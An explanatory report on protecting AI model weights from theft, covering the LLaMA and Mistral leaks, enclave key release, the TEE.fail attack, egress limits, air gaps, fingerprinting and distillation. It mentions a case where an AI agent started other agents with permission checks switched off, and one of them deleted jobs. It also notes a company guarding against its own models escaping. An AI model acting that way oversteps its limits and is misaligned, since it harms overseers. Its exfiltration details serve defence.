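The best-known leak of model weights began with copies that Meta had shared lawfully. In February 2023, the company announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, and gave the files to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the weights through BitTorrent, a network in which each downloader also passes pieces of the file to others. Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not recall those already on private computers.

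A custody record would have listed every approved recipient but would not have identified the leaker. The researchers all received the same weights, so a hash could show that the leaked files were Meta's but not whose copy they came from. To trace the leak to one recipient, Meta would have had to mark each copy differently, as some organisations do with secret documents.

The Mistral leak also came from outside the developer. The company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases, the weights were leaked by people who had received them legitimately, so tighter security on the developer's servers would not have prevented either leak.

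According to TIME's *Exclusive Report*, published in April 2025, officials and data-centre operators told Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises the American government, about an attack on a leading technology company's AI data centre in which someone stole intellectual property. It is uncertain whether that included weights. In 2026 hackers stole and auctioned private data from Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *aisn 71 cyberattacks and datacenter moratorium bill*. That theft is not known to have included weights.

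### Why the lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence

The lack of confirmed cases in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is not very reassuring, because thefts don't necessarily become public. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known because someone posted the files, and anyone who auctions a stolen model has to advertise it to buyers. An intelligence service that wants to study or use a model has a strong reason to keep its copy secret.

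The victim may not know either, because the original files are still in place. According to RAND, most advanced, persistent intruders remain in a network for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public. A company that discovers a theft may keep quiet to protect its reputation or an investigation.

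A simple calculation shows how little the silence reveals. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a state has stolen a leading model, and that such a theft would have had a 10% chance of becoming public by now. After hearing of no case, that person should lower the estimate only to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47%.

If thefts had a 90% chance of becoming public, the same lack of public reports would lower the estimated probability of a theft from 50% to 9%. The 50% starting figure is arbitrary. The lack of reports is not evidence that a theft has happened, and it mostly leaves people's opinions unchanged.

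## Encryption and transfer limits as substitutes for physical custody

A developer may never notice a theft of its model weights, but it can try to make the stolen copy useless by encrypting the weights and giving the key only to approved chips. It can also cap the amount of data that may leave its systems, to try to slow the copying enough that someone has time to stop it.

### Weights that only approved chips can read

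Model weights are easy to encrypt on a disk but harder to protect while the model runs, because the chip needs the unencrypted numbers to calculate with them. Methods of computing on encrypted numbers exist, but they are not yet practical for large models, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular). The weights therefore have to be readable somewhere, and on an ordinary server anyone who controls the operating system can copy them from memory. Customers' questions are exposed in the same way. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on private AI services, notes that a cloud company can examine the memory of the virtual machines it rents out.

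Confidential computing uses an enclave, an area of memory that the hardware closes off even from the operating system. The hardware also disables debugging tools that could reveal the enclave's contents, and signs an attestation of the program inside.

Before sending out a model, the developer encrypts its weights with a data key. It then encrypts the data key with a second key, which stays in a key server. The encrypted weights can now sit in ordinary cloud storage. To start a copy of the model, the operator's machine and the key server go through six steps:

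1. The machine starts a small program, the loader, inside an enclave and gives it the encrypted weights.
2. The loader generates a new pair of keys. The private key never leaves the enclave.
3. The hardware signs an attestation that includes a hash of the loader and the new public key.
4. The loader sends the attestation and the encrypted data key to the key server.
5. The key server checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved loader. If both are correct, it decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the loader's public key and sends it back.
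6. The loader recovers the data key, decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chip.

The attestation has to include the public key because an intruder might otherwise intercept a genuine attestation and attach their own key to it. If the hardware's signature covers the public key, the intruder receives a message that only the genuine loader can open.

The key server also keeps a better record than a storage log, which shows only that someone read a file. The key server's log shows which program received the key and on which hardware. If the loader discards the key when it shuts down, the log gains an entry each time the model starts.

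Encryption makes the secret much smaller. A 2.8-terabyte file is hard to move unnoticed, but a typical data key is only 32 bytes, so a thief who already has the encrypted file could copy the key out by hand. Changing the key later doesn't protect a stolen file, because the old key still opens it. The developer has to destroy the old key, as with expired cipher keys, and hope that nobody has copied it.

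### Who controls the key server

A developer can put the key server in three places. The most convenient is the key service of the cloud company that also runs the model, which may already support enclaves. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how an intruder who took over the developer's administrator account could find the encrypted weights, edit the key service's access policy and decrypt the weights without having to break any encryption.

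The developer can instead run its own key server on a separate machine, so that an intruder in the cloud account can't change the policy. The developer then has to protect the server's keys, secure the server's connection to the enclaves and check attestations correctly, all of which are hard to do well.

The third option is to run the key server inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves it. RAND's two highest security levels, SL4 and SL5, effectively require this. Some enclaves have no permanent storage, however, so the developer might have to keep one running at all times to avoid losing the key.

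For an especially dangerous model, the developer could keep the key server offline except when someone needs to start the model. This would suit a research model that runs once a week better than a commercial service that starts hundreds of copies every morning.

Encryption also doesn't protect readable copies of the weights made before it was applied. Developers normally train a model outside an enclave, which leaves such copies on the training machines. They can delete these copies after encrypting the finished model, or train it in an enclave. A thief who found a forgotten readable backup could bypass the encryption.

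The loader is another possible weak point because it handles the decrypted weights. Its code contains no secrets, so it can be published, which lets outsiders check that it doesn't leak anything. They also need to know that the running program matches the published code. If the build process is reproducible, several parties can each compile the code and compare the results. Without this comparison, an intruder who tampered with the build system could get a malicious loader approved, and the key server would give it the key.

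### Speed and support on Nvidia hardware

Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting the data that passes between a server's central processor and its GPU. Calculations inside the GPU run at nearly normal speed. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical language model queries, and almost none for larger models and longer texts.

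Many developers could afford even a 7% loss. An operator with 16,000 chips would need about 1,200 more to serve the same number of customers. At $30,000 to $40,000 each, the extra chips would cost $36 million to $48 million, while a leading closed model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. But the largest model in the tests had 70 billion weights, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3. The loss could be larger for a model that has to run on several servers, because it exchanges much more data between chips.

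To provide this protection, a GPU needs an enclave in the central processor that exchanges keys with it and manages the flow of data, according to Intel (2026). Intel's attestation service can check the GPU and the enclave together. In June 2026 the service listed the H100 and B200 as supported and accepted up to eight GPUs in one request. The H100 can therefore produce attestations, although Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence doesn't yet use them.

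Eight B200s have too little memory for Kimi K3 at one byte per weight. The model would fit at half a byte per weight, but with little memory left for the calculations. Larger models need protected connections between servers, which the paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic does not cover. Nvidia has announced that its newer Vera Rubin racks extend the protection across 72 GPUs.

Key release also makes the service depend on more outside systems. Intel's attestation service normally passes the GPU's evidence to Nvidia for checking. If Nvidia's service is down, Intel issues no attestation result. Copies already running could continue, but an operator might be unable to start new ones.

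### Designs and deployments

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a system the company was building for its own models. Most of the software that serves customers stays outside the protected part, so engineers can change it often without putting the weights at risk. A small loader on a separate virtual machine handles the decrypted weights. It runs only programs signed by a secure build server, whose signature shows that several engineers have reviewed the code. Not all AI chips fully supported confidential computing, so Anthropic planned to rely on its cloud providers for physical security and for the software that separates virtual machines. The company called the work an early sketch and did not say when it would deploy the system.

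Nvidia has published a design for installing a developer's closed model on a customer's own machines. The model arrives encrypted, and a key service releases the key only after checking the hardware and software. The design is meant to prevent the customer from reading the weights, and the developer can't see the customer's data. If this works, it would reduce the risk of leaks like Mistral's, which began with a customer that had early access.

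In May 2025, *Mind the Trust Gap* (Hazy Research, 2025), from a Stanford laboratory, described a prototype for private chat on an H100. The researchers had to write their own code because they found none ready to use. Ten months later, Tinfoil (2026) began a commercial service offering protected machines with up to eight H200 or B200 GPUs, on which customers can run their own closed models. The company says that even it can't see what happens inside, but this claim depends on whether the enclave withstands someone with access to the hardware.

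### Attacks on protected hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed an attack called TEE.fail (TEE stands for "trusted execution environment", another name for an enclave). They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory, recorded the encrypted data passing through, and recovered secret keys from patterns the encryption leaves in that data. These included attestation keys from fully updated machines that counted as trustworthy, according to the researchers' website (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). The device costs about $1,000, according to a list of such attacks on the blog Unmitigated Risk.

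TEE.fail also works on DDR5, the type of memory in current servers, while two earlier attacks that autumn, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older type. It affects enclaves on Intel and AMD processors. Nvidia's protection depends on these enclaves, so the researchers could use the stolen keys to run AI programs on a GPU without protection, according to SecurityWeek.

Someone who stole an attestation key could set up a false enclave, sign a false attestation and request the data key from the key server. The attestation would have a valid signature and name an approved program. This theft would do more damage than stealing a key used for location checks, because a thief who obtains the data key once can decrypt the whole model and copy it freely, while a smuggler who extracts one chip's key can fake only that chip's location.

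Intel replied to *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this kind remain out of scope. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to release a fix. Their position is reasonable for a guarded data centre, where a stranger can't easily open a server and install a device. It is much less reassuring when a model runs on a customer's premises, since the customer has the hardware and as much time as it wants. Nvidia's design lets a developer keep "exclusive control" of the weights there, but a customer with a good electronics laboratory might be able to take that control away.

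At SL4 and SL5, RAND also calls for enclaves that resist physical attacks, which is more than vendors offer and a protection Intel excludes. To reach these levels with current hardware, developers therefore have to guard the machines as well as encrypt the weights. They can also make a stolen key harder to use by having the key server accept requests only from listed machines at expected network addresses.

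Other attacks on the Unmitigated Risk list use software or observe encrypted data differently. They include CacheWarp, a 2023 attack that let software tamper with AMD enclaves, and HyperTheft, which extracted model weights in 2024. Manufacturers can correct some flaws with updates, so confidential computing still makes theft considerably harder. An ordinary administrator can copy readable weights with a single command, while TEE.fail requires special equipment and access to the server.

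### The time needed to copy a model

If intruders reach readable weights despite the encryption, they still have to get them out. An egress limit caps how much data may leave a protected system in a given time. For a file of *S* bytes and a permitted rate of *r* bits per second, the copying time is

*t* = 8*S* / *r*,

because a byte has eight bits. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each fills one terabyte. The table also shows Kimi K3, at 2.8 terabytes, and the first model compressed to half a byte per weight.

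| Permitted rate | 1 TB | 2.8 TB | 0.5 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 37 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 62 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 259 days | 46 days |

A transfer limit gives defenders time to find the intruder. Suppose the security team has a 2% chance of noticing an intrusion on any given day (an invented figure). An intruder who needs one day to copy the weights escapes notice 98% of the time, but one who needs 93 days does so only about 15% of the time. If the team never looks for intruders, the limit only delays the theft. Even a thief who succeeds after nine months may find that better models have appeared.

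A patient thief could send data at a rate well below the transfer limit. If the cap is 100 Mbit/s, a steady leak of 1 Mbit/s uses only 1% of it and may look like ordinary variation. Under a cap of 2 Mbit/s, the same leak would use half of the permitted traffic. A low cap therefore slows a theft and makes it easier to detect.

### Anthropic's egress controls

Anthropic introduced transfer limits in May 2025. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as preliminary and more experimental than the company's other measures, most of which were established practice elsewhere. Security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even an intruder who had broken through most other defences would find it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed.

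The company also reported that setting the limits had an immediate benefit. Its engineers had to find out which data was leaving its systems and why, and this helped them detect and respond to other problems. The report doesn't include the permitted rate, so outsiders can't tell how long a theft would take.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report still listed egress limits among its ten main controls for weight security, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is. Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the ten controls from the public version without identifying which six. This may keep useful details from attackers, but it also prevents readers from judging whether the egress limits have serious gaps.

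At the end of that month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced a stricter rule, under which its computing clusters block all outgoing traffic by default. Engineers must permit each necessary connection instead of trying to list every dangerous one. The company says it must now guard against its own AI models escaping its systems, as well as against human thieves. It is also considering another limit on outgoing data at the loader, the only part of its planned system that would handle readable weights.

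### Answers to customers

A company can't block all outbound data, because a commercial model has to send answers to its users. A service that produces a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends four megabytes a second. An intruder who could replace all the answers with pieces of the weight file would get one terabyte out in about 2.9 days, or in about seven hours at ten million tokens a second.

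Customers would quickly notice if they received meaningless data instead of answers, so this is the extreme case. A more careful intruder might hide one bit in the choice of each token. A million tokens a second would then carry 1 Mbit/s, and the theft would again take about 93 days. The intruder would also have to collect all these answers, perhaps by opening thousands of customer accounts.

The developer can make stealing the weights much harder by limiting each machine's outgoing data separately. Suppose 1,000 copies of the model together produce a million tokens a second, or 4 megabytes. If each copy is limited to the 4 kilobytes a second it needs, an intruder who controls one copy would need almost eight years to send out a terabyte. An intruder who controls 100 copies would still need 29 days. But if all the answers leave through one shared gateway, an intruder who takes over the gateway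 can use the whole 4 megabytes a second.

A developer that wants to send a 2.8-terabyte model to a new data centre won't wait the 259 days the transfer would take under the limit, so it needs a fast route that is exempt. A thief would try to use the same route. This is a good reason to combine transfer limits with encryption, allowing only encrypted weights on the exempt route and keeping the key on another system.

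### Compression, insiders and removable drives

The copying times assume that the thief copies the whole file. Rounding the weights to half a byte each halves the time, and rounding to a quarter of a byte halves it again, though the model gets worse as the weights become less precise. Lossless compression saves less because the weights look almost random. A developer should therefore base its transfer limit on the smallest version that would still be worth stealing. If that version is a quarter of the original size, copying it at 1 Mbit/s takes 23 days instead of 93.

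Insiders can weaken a transfer limit. An administrator might raise the cap, exempt a machine or send the weights through a connection that nobody has measured. Exceptions also accumulate for innocent reasons, because blocked jobs delay people's work. In 2025, Anthropic said that one of its remaining tasks was to reduce the exceptions and bypasses to its controls.

Egress limits don't apply to removable drives, because the data never crosses the network. A fast portable drive can write one gigabyte a second, so an insider could copy a terabyte in about 17 minutes and carry it out in a pocket. Data centres have to prevent this with older methods, such as disabled ports, locked racks, searches at the door and the controlled destruction of old drives. Drives that hold only encrypted weights are far less useful to steal, provided the key is stored elsewhere.

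### Approval by a second person

Many companies also require two people to agree before anyone gets access to the weights, so a thief who steals one employee's password and security key still needs someone else's approval. At Anthropic, an employee requesting access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and wait for a second person to approve the request. The permission expires automatically. According to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the same rule covers other sensitive resources.

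Anthropic requires a second person to approve requests for access to the weights, but that person doesn't necessarily watch what happens next. This rule is weaker than the one for the most sensitive cipher keys, which required two people to be present the whole time. A dishonest engineer could get permission for real work and copy the weights while doing it. Anthropic's current security standard doesn't cover such "sophisticated insiders", its term for anyone who has or can request access to systems that process the weights.

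Approvals slow research mostly through waiting and interruption. Suppose 30 engineers each make five requests a day and each approval takes five minutes. Their colleagues would spend 12.5 hours a day on approvals, and the engineers would wait even longer whenever no approver was free. People who approve 150 requests a day are also likely to stop reading them. RAND's restricted interfaces would require far fewer approvals.

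People can't approve every automatic access to the weights, because programs load them whenever a copy of the model starts, so companies have to review the programs instead. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to sensitive code, and it has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights.

An incident in its August report shows how such controls can fail. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many other jobs, according to rud.is. The company noticed only because the jobs disappeared. The blog does not mention any access to weights, but an agent that copied a file instead of deleting jobs might have gone unnoticed.

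### Isolated networks

The strictest egress limit is to let no data out by using an isolated, or air-gapped, network. It has no connection to the internet, so an intruder elsewhere can't reach it directly and stolen data can't leave over a cable. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep its weights on such networks, and saw egress limits as a step towards this. RAND's SL5 requires such a network for everything except the machines that serve customers.

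That exception is large, because a popular model may run on thousands of machines that need a connection to the public. Isolation is easier when all the users are inside the network too. Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's models for American national security agencies, runs in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Its users need security clearances and must work from approved networks. In February 2026 Anthropic was not monitoring how they used it, and so had given up one of the main safeguards of a closed model. The programme's most capable model was also older than the best one on public sale, though isolation may not be the reason.

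An isolated network slows down researchers' ordinary tasks. They can't download a software library or dataset when they need it, and someone has to check each one and carry it in. They may also have to work in a particular building, which excludes remote staff. Outside companies can't easily help when a machine fails. Drives that bring in updates can carry malicious software, so isolation makes it more important to inspect removable media.

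It is uncertain how much network isolation would slow research, but even Anthropic's partial measures required a large effort. From April 2026 it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, reassigned some researchers who had been training models, and paused most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work. By then the company had mainly reduced access, closed unnecessary connections and replaced old systems. It had not isolated its networks, and researchers could still use the internet.

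## Recognising a copied model

If a thief gets past the encryption and transfer limits, the owner may next encounter the stolen model when another company offers a suspiciously similar one. A hash can't identify an altered copy, so the owner needs a model fingerprint, a measurable trait that can show one model derives from another.

The traits the owner can measure depend on their access to the suspect model. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes methods that use the model's weights, methods that use its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text), and methods that use only its answers to questions. An examiner can read the weights if the suspect has published them or a court orders their disclosure. If a thief keeps the file private and sells answers over the internet, the owner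 can only ask the model questions.

### Fingerprints computed from the weights

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer contains several large tables of weights, called matrices, and four of them control attention, the way one word in a text influences another. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) compares two models in three steps:

1. For each layer, calculate the standard deviation of the weights in each attention matrix, which measures how widely they are spread. A model with 48 layers gives four sequences of 48 numbers.
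2. Rescale each sequence so that only its pattern across the layers counts, not its overall size.
3. Correlate each sequence with the matching one from the suspect. A correlation of 1 means that the patterns are the same, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that further training shifts most weights a little but barely changes their standard deviation within a layer. A thief could also defeat a number-by-number comparison by reordering the weights inside a matrix, with matching changes elsewhere so that the model behaves as before, but reordering leaves the standard deviation unchanged.

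The October 2026 spectral method starts from singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. It takes one number per layer from a different set of matrices and needs only the model file. *FNF* (2026) instead gives both models the same texts and compares their internal activity. It reports that this identifies a derived model even if someone has repackaged the weights in a different architecture. The examiner must be able to run the suspect model and read its internal activity.

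A high correlation does not prove that a model was copied. Two independently trained models may share a pattern because early and late layers do different jobs in both, just as the heights of two unrelated children, measured every year, correlate strongly because both children grow. Neighbouring layers also tend to resemble each other, so 48 layers provide fewer than 48 independent pieces of evidence.

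An examiner therefore has to know what correlations unrelated models produce. A method that raises no false alarms in 100 independent comparisons of unrelated models could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 3%, since a method with that rate would pass all 100 about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The survey also describes MDIR, a method that calculates a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would match at least as strongly. According to the survey, MDIR is more reliable than plain similarity scores when someone has reordered the weights or trained the model much further.

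### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

Huawei published several AI products on 30 June 2025, including Pangu Pro MoE, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Four days later, an account called HonestAGI posted the paper *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* on the code-sharing site GitHub. The paper reported a correlation of 0.927 between the attention weights of Pangu, which has 72 billion weights in total, and those of Alibaba's much smaller Qwen 2.5 14B.

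The unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, according to zhangxinyue (2025) on the Chinese technology site TMTPost. The post also pointed to a Qwen team copyright notice in Huawei's published code.

The next day, Huawei's research laboratory denied that it had built the model by further training another company's model, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). It said it had trained Pangu on its own Ascend chips and followed the usual rules when it used others' open-source code.

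The copyright notice is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, and Huawei's reply did not really dispute this. But a company can reuse someone else's code and still train its own weights from scratch. The correlation is more direct evidence about the weights, but it is hard to say how much 0.927 proves without comparing it to the correlations between many unrelated models of similar design. HonestAGI also published the analysis anonymously and later removed it, so readers can't question the author about it.

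Alibaba had published Qwen's weights for others to use, so the dispute was about whether Huawei had told the truth when it called its model independent, not about theft in the usual sense. Anyone can repeat the measurement because both sets of weights are public. The owner of a closed model could not expect a thief to make the stolen weights available for such a comparison.

### Prompts with planted answers

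An owner may only be able to send prompts to a suspected copy. To prepare for this, the owner can plant a mark in the model before release by training it to give particular answers to a few secret prompts that ordinary users would never type. The owner later sends the same prompts to the suspected copy. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this is the same technique as a backdoor, in which an attacker secretly trains a model to react to a trigger.

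One of the better-known schemes is Chain & Hash, which Russinovich and Salem introduced in 2024. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) tested it with the following set-up:

1. The owner writes ten secret questions and a list of 256 possible answers.
2. A hash function assigns one of the 256 answers to each question.
3. The owner trains the model on 192 examples of each question with its answer, including versions with extra text around them, and on 220 ordinary examples.
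4. To test a suspect, the owner asks each question once. If at least two of the answers match, the test counts the suspect as a copy.

The hash in step 2 protects the suspect because it leaves the accuser far less freedom to choose the answers afterwards. Without it, a dishonest accuser could ask someone else's model ten odd questions, write down the answers and claim to have planted them. Depositing the questions with a notary before the release would remove most of the remaining doubt.

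If an unrelated model picked one of the 256 answers at random each time, the chance of two or more matches would be

*P* = 1 − (255/256)¹⁰ − 10 × (1/256) × (255/256)⁹ ≈ 0.0007,

or about one in 1,500. That is enough to justify a closer look at one suspect. It is too weak for an owner who tests thousands of models, since a few innocent ones would fail. Real models don't choose at random either. An unrelated model would rarely hit on an unusual answer, but might often give a common one such as "yes".

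### What five matches prove

Suppose unrelated models give the planted answer to any one of the owner's prompts 1% of the time, and that the matches are independent. If a suspect matches all five prompts, the probability of this happening by chance is

0.01⁵ = 0.0000000001,

or one in ten billion. No court would need more, if the assumption of independence were true.

The assumption that matches on different prompts are independent may be false for several reasons. The prompts might be so similar that a model that gets one right tends to get them all right. The suspect and the owner's model might both descend from a public model that already gave those answers. Or an employee might have posted the prompts and answers online, where other developers collected them as training data. If only one unrelated model in 1,000 had learned all five answers in this way, the chance of a false match would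 be at least one in 1,000, ten million times the calculated figure. The same doubt weakened the genetic evidence in the anthrax case.

Owners can rule out some false matches by putting the prompts to many models that were not copied from their own model, including any that share an ancestor with it, and discarding every prompt that one of them answers correctly. They should also count all the suspects they have tested. If the chance of a coincidental match is one in ten billion for each model, testing 10,000 models raises it to about one in a million, so a match is still strong evidence.

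*iSeal* (2025) ties the planted answers to a secret key, so that outsiders can neither find nor falsely claim the mark. In its tests, none of the three guessed keys triggered the mark. Three guesses are few, but the paper also gives a theoretical argument for why guessing should fail.

### How well planted answers survive

A thief who suspects a model contains a mark will try to remove the mark. *CTCC* (2025) lists the threats a mark has to withstand: further training, merging (combining the weights with another model's), pruning (deleting the less important weights) and filters that stop suspicious prompts before they reach the model. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) adds compression to the list, and says the prompts used to test for the mark should look like ordinary text so that a filter doesn't block them.

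Published results conflict on whether these marks survive changes to a model. In *The Shape of Ownership*, Chain & Hash still gave 60%, 90% and 60% of its planted answers in three tests after compression to 8 bits per weight, and the same after compression to 4 bits. It needs only two matches in ten, so it passed every test. But Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) write in *From Bits to Beliefs* that compression, further training, pruning and merging can all easily disrupt marks of this kind.

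Both papers propose a rival method, which creates an incentive to find faults in older ones. The good result for Chain & Hash is therefore more credible than the general criticism, at least for compression. However, compression is a mild test because it is meant to preserve the model's behaviour as closely as possible, while further training is meant to change it. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) also studies ways to suppress planted answers deliberately, so a scheme that survives ordinary changes may still fail against a thief who knows the literature.

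Hong and colleagues spread the evidence over many natural yes-or-no questions instead of a few exact answers. Each match is then much weaker evidence, since random guessing would match half the time, but the signature can remain convincing even if some matches are lost. If a suspect model gives the planted answer to 80 of 100 questions, the probability of doing at least that well by guessing is about one in 1.8 billion. They report that, in tests on three models, the owner could recover the signature after further training, pruning, compression and merging. Unrelated models don't answer at random, though, so the owner again has to check how they answer.

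A failed test clears nobody. The suspect may be innocent, or the thief may have trained the mark away.

### Marks that identify the leaker

The methods described so far can show where a model came from but not who leaked it. To trace a leak like LLaMA's to one recipient, a developer has to put a different mark in each copy and record who received it.

The mark can be a long string of bits hidden in tiny changes to the weights. When a copy surfaces, an examiner reads its string and compares it with the string assigned to each recipient. *ZK-Trace* (2026) tested such marks on small models that classify pictures or detect interference with satellite navigation. On each dataset, it identified the right recipient in all 100 trials with ten marked copies in circulation, and in all 400 trials with 40 copies. If the trials are independent, the error rate for a single leaker is probably below 1%.

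The examiner has to avoid accusing an innocent recipient. Suppose each copy carries 512 random bits, the length *ZK-Trace* uses for marks in the weights. An innocent recipient's string will match the leaked one at about 256 positions by chance, with a standard deviation of √512 / 2, or about 11. With 40 recipients, the examiner can keep the total chance of a false accusation below one in 1,000 by limiting the chance for each recipient to one in 40,000, which means accusing only someone whose string matches at 303 or more positions. *ZK-Trace* sets the same overall limit for each investigation, but its limit also covers a check for tampering.

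Recipients can weaken the evidence by pooling their copies. If two recipients average their weights, the marks survive where their bits agree and cancel where they differ. In the 512-bit example, each recipient's bits would still match at about 384 positions (256 where the two agree and half of the other 256 by chance), so the examiner could identify both. In practice, however, the marks are faint and averaging makes them fainter. *BlackCATT* (2026) found that ordinary marks failed against pooling in federated learning, where many participants train a model together and each receives copies of it.

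A weakened mark can also implicate the wrong person. *Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking* (2026) describes this danger for marked audio files. Someone can average several legitimate copies without knowing how the marks work, and the result may match an innocent user or no registered user at all.

Developers can use codes designed for pooled copies, but these reduce the model's quality. In *ZK-Trace*, marks built to withstand three colluding recipients reduced the copies' accuracy by 4.8 percentage points on the navigation task and 6.1 points on the pictures. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a slightly better model is very unlikely to accept that loss. The loss may be smaller for large language models, which have many more weights to hide a mark in, but *ZK-Trace* did not test any.

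Even a perfect mark shows only which copy of the model was stolen. If an intruder steals the weights from a customer's server, they can be traced to that customer, but the mark won't show who the intruder was.

### Miqu

The Mistral leak of January 2024 involved a marked copy. An unknown person posted a model called Miqu, which soon attracted attention for its strong performance. It beat every language model except GPT-4 in one benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Users guessed that it came from Mistral, and some suspected the company had leaked it on purpose.

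Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed that Miqu was an old Mistral model and that a customer's employee had leaked a watermarked copy, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. He did not explain what kind of watermark it was or whether it had led Mistral to the customer. The public evidence therefore supports the claim that a marked copy leaked and Mistral knew whose employee was responsible, but not the stronger claim that a per-copy mark identified the source.

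Mensch's admission settled the public question of whether Miqu was Mistral's. A weight fingerprint should have shown that Miqu derived from Meta's Llama 2, because Mistral had lawfully built the old model on Llama 2's published weights. That result would have been correct, but it would not have identified Mistral as the company that had trained the model further.

### Copying abilities without copying weights

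In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The practice becomes contentious when a competitor collects the teacher's outputs in breach of the provider's terms.

Limits on outgoing data are almost useless against distillation, because the provider sells the answers. The volume is also small. If 16 million exchanges average 1,000 tokens of output at four bytes each, the total is 64 gigabytes, a fraction of the size of a large weight file. Even a few thousand answers can be useful. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training one of Alibaba's models, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*.

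Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In February, it accused three Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to get around this restriction (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, it made a larger accusation in a letter to two US senators. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes the letter, which Reuters saw.

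| Accused by Anthropic | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for the first three together | February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | | February 2026 |
| Operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | June 2026 |

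OpenAI and Google made similar complaints in February. Google described one campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to reproduce its Gemini model's reasoning in languages other than English, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

### How providers notice distillation

The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba's affiliates lasted 45 days, from 22 April to 5 June, and involved 28.8 million exchanges over 25,000 accounts. Spread evenly, that is about 26 exchanges a day for each account, no more than a busy programmer might send, so a provider that looks at one account at a time would see nothing odd.

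Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts. In one example it gives, a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst looks harmless, but becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Shared payment methods and synchronised timing can also connect accounts. The company uses automatic classifiers to find prompts that ask the model to write out its reasoning step by step, because such reasoning makes good training material.

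Many of the accounts belong to resellers. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic closes an account, the reseller opens another. The mixing makes distillation requests harder to count, because someone has to decide which requests were for training and which came from ordinary Claude users.

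*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, published by the NSA, CISA and FBI in September 2026, advises providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and to share what they find with cloud companies and resellers. The agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful as training data. The risk is that a wrongly suspected honest customer would get worse answers without being told. The agencies add that some distillers already check the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures.

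These methods don't work if the distiller never contacts the provider. Companies can instead buy other people's conversations with a model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this as harder to stop than direct querying.

### Denials and doubts

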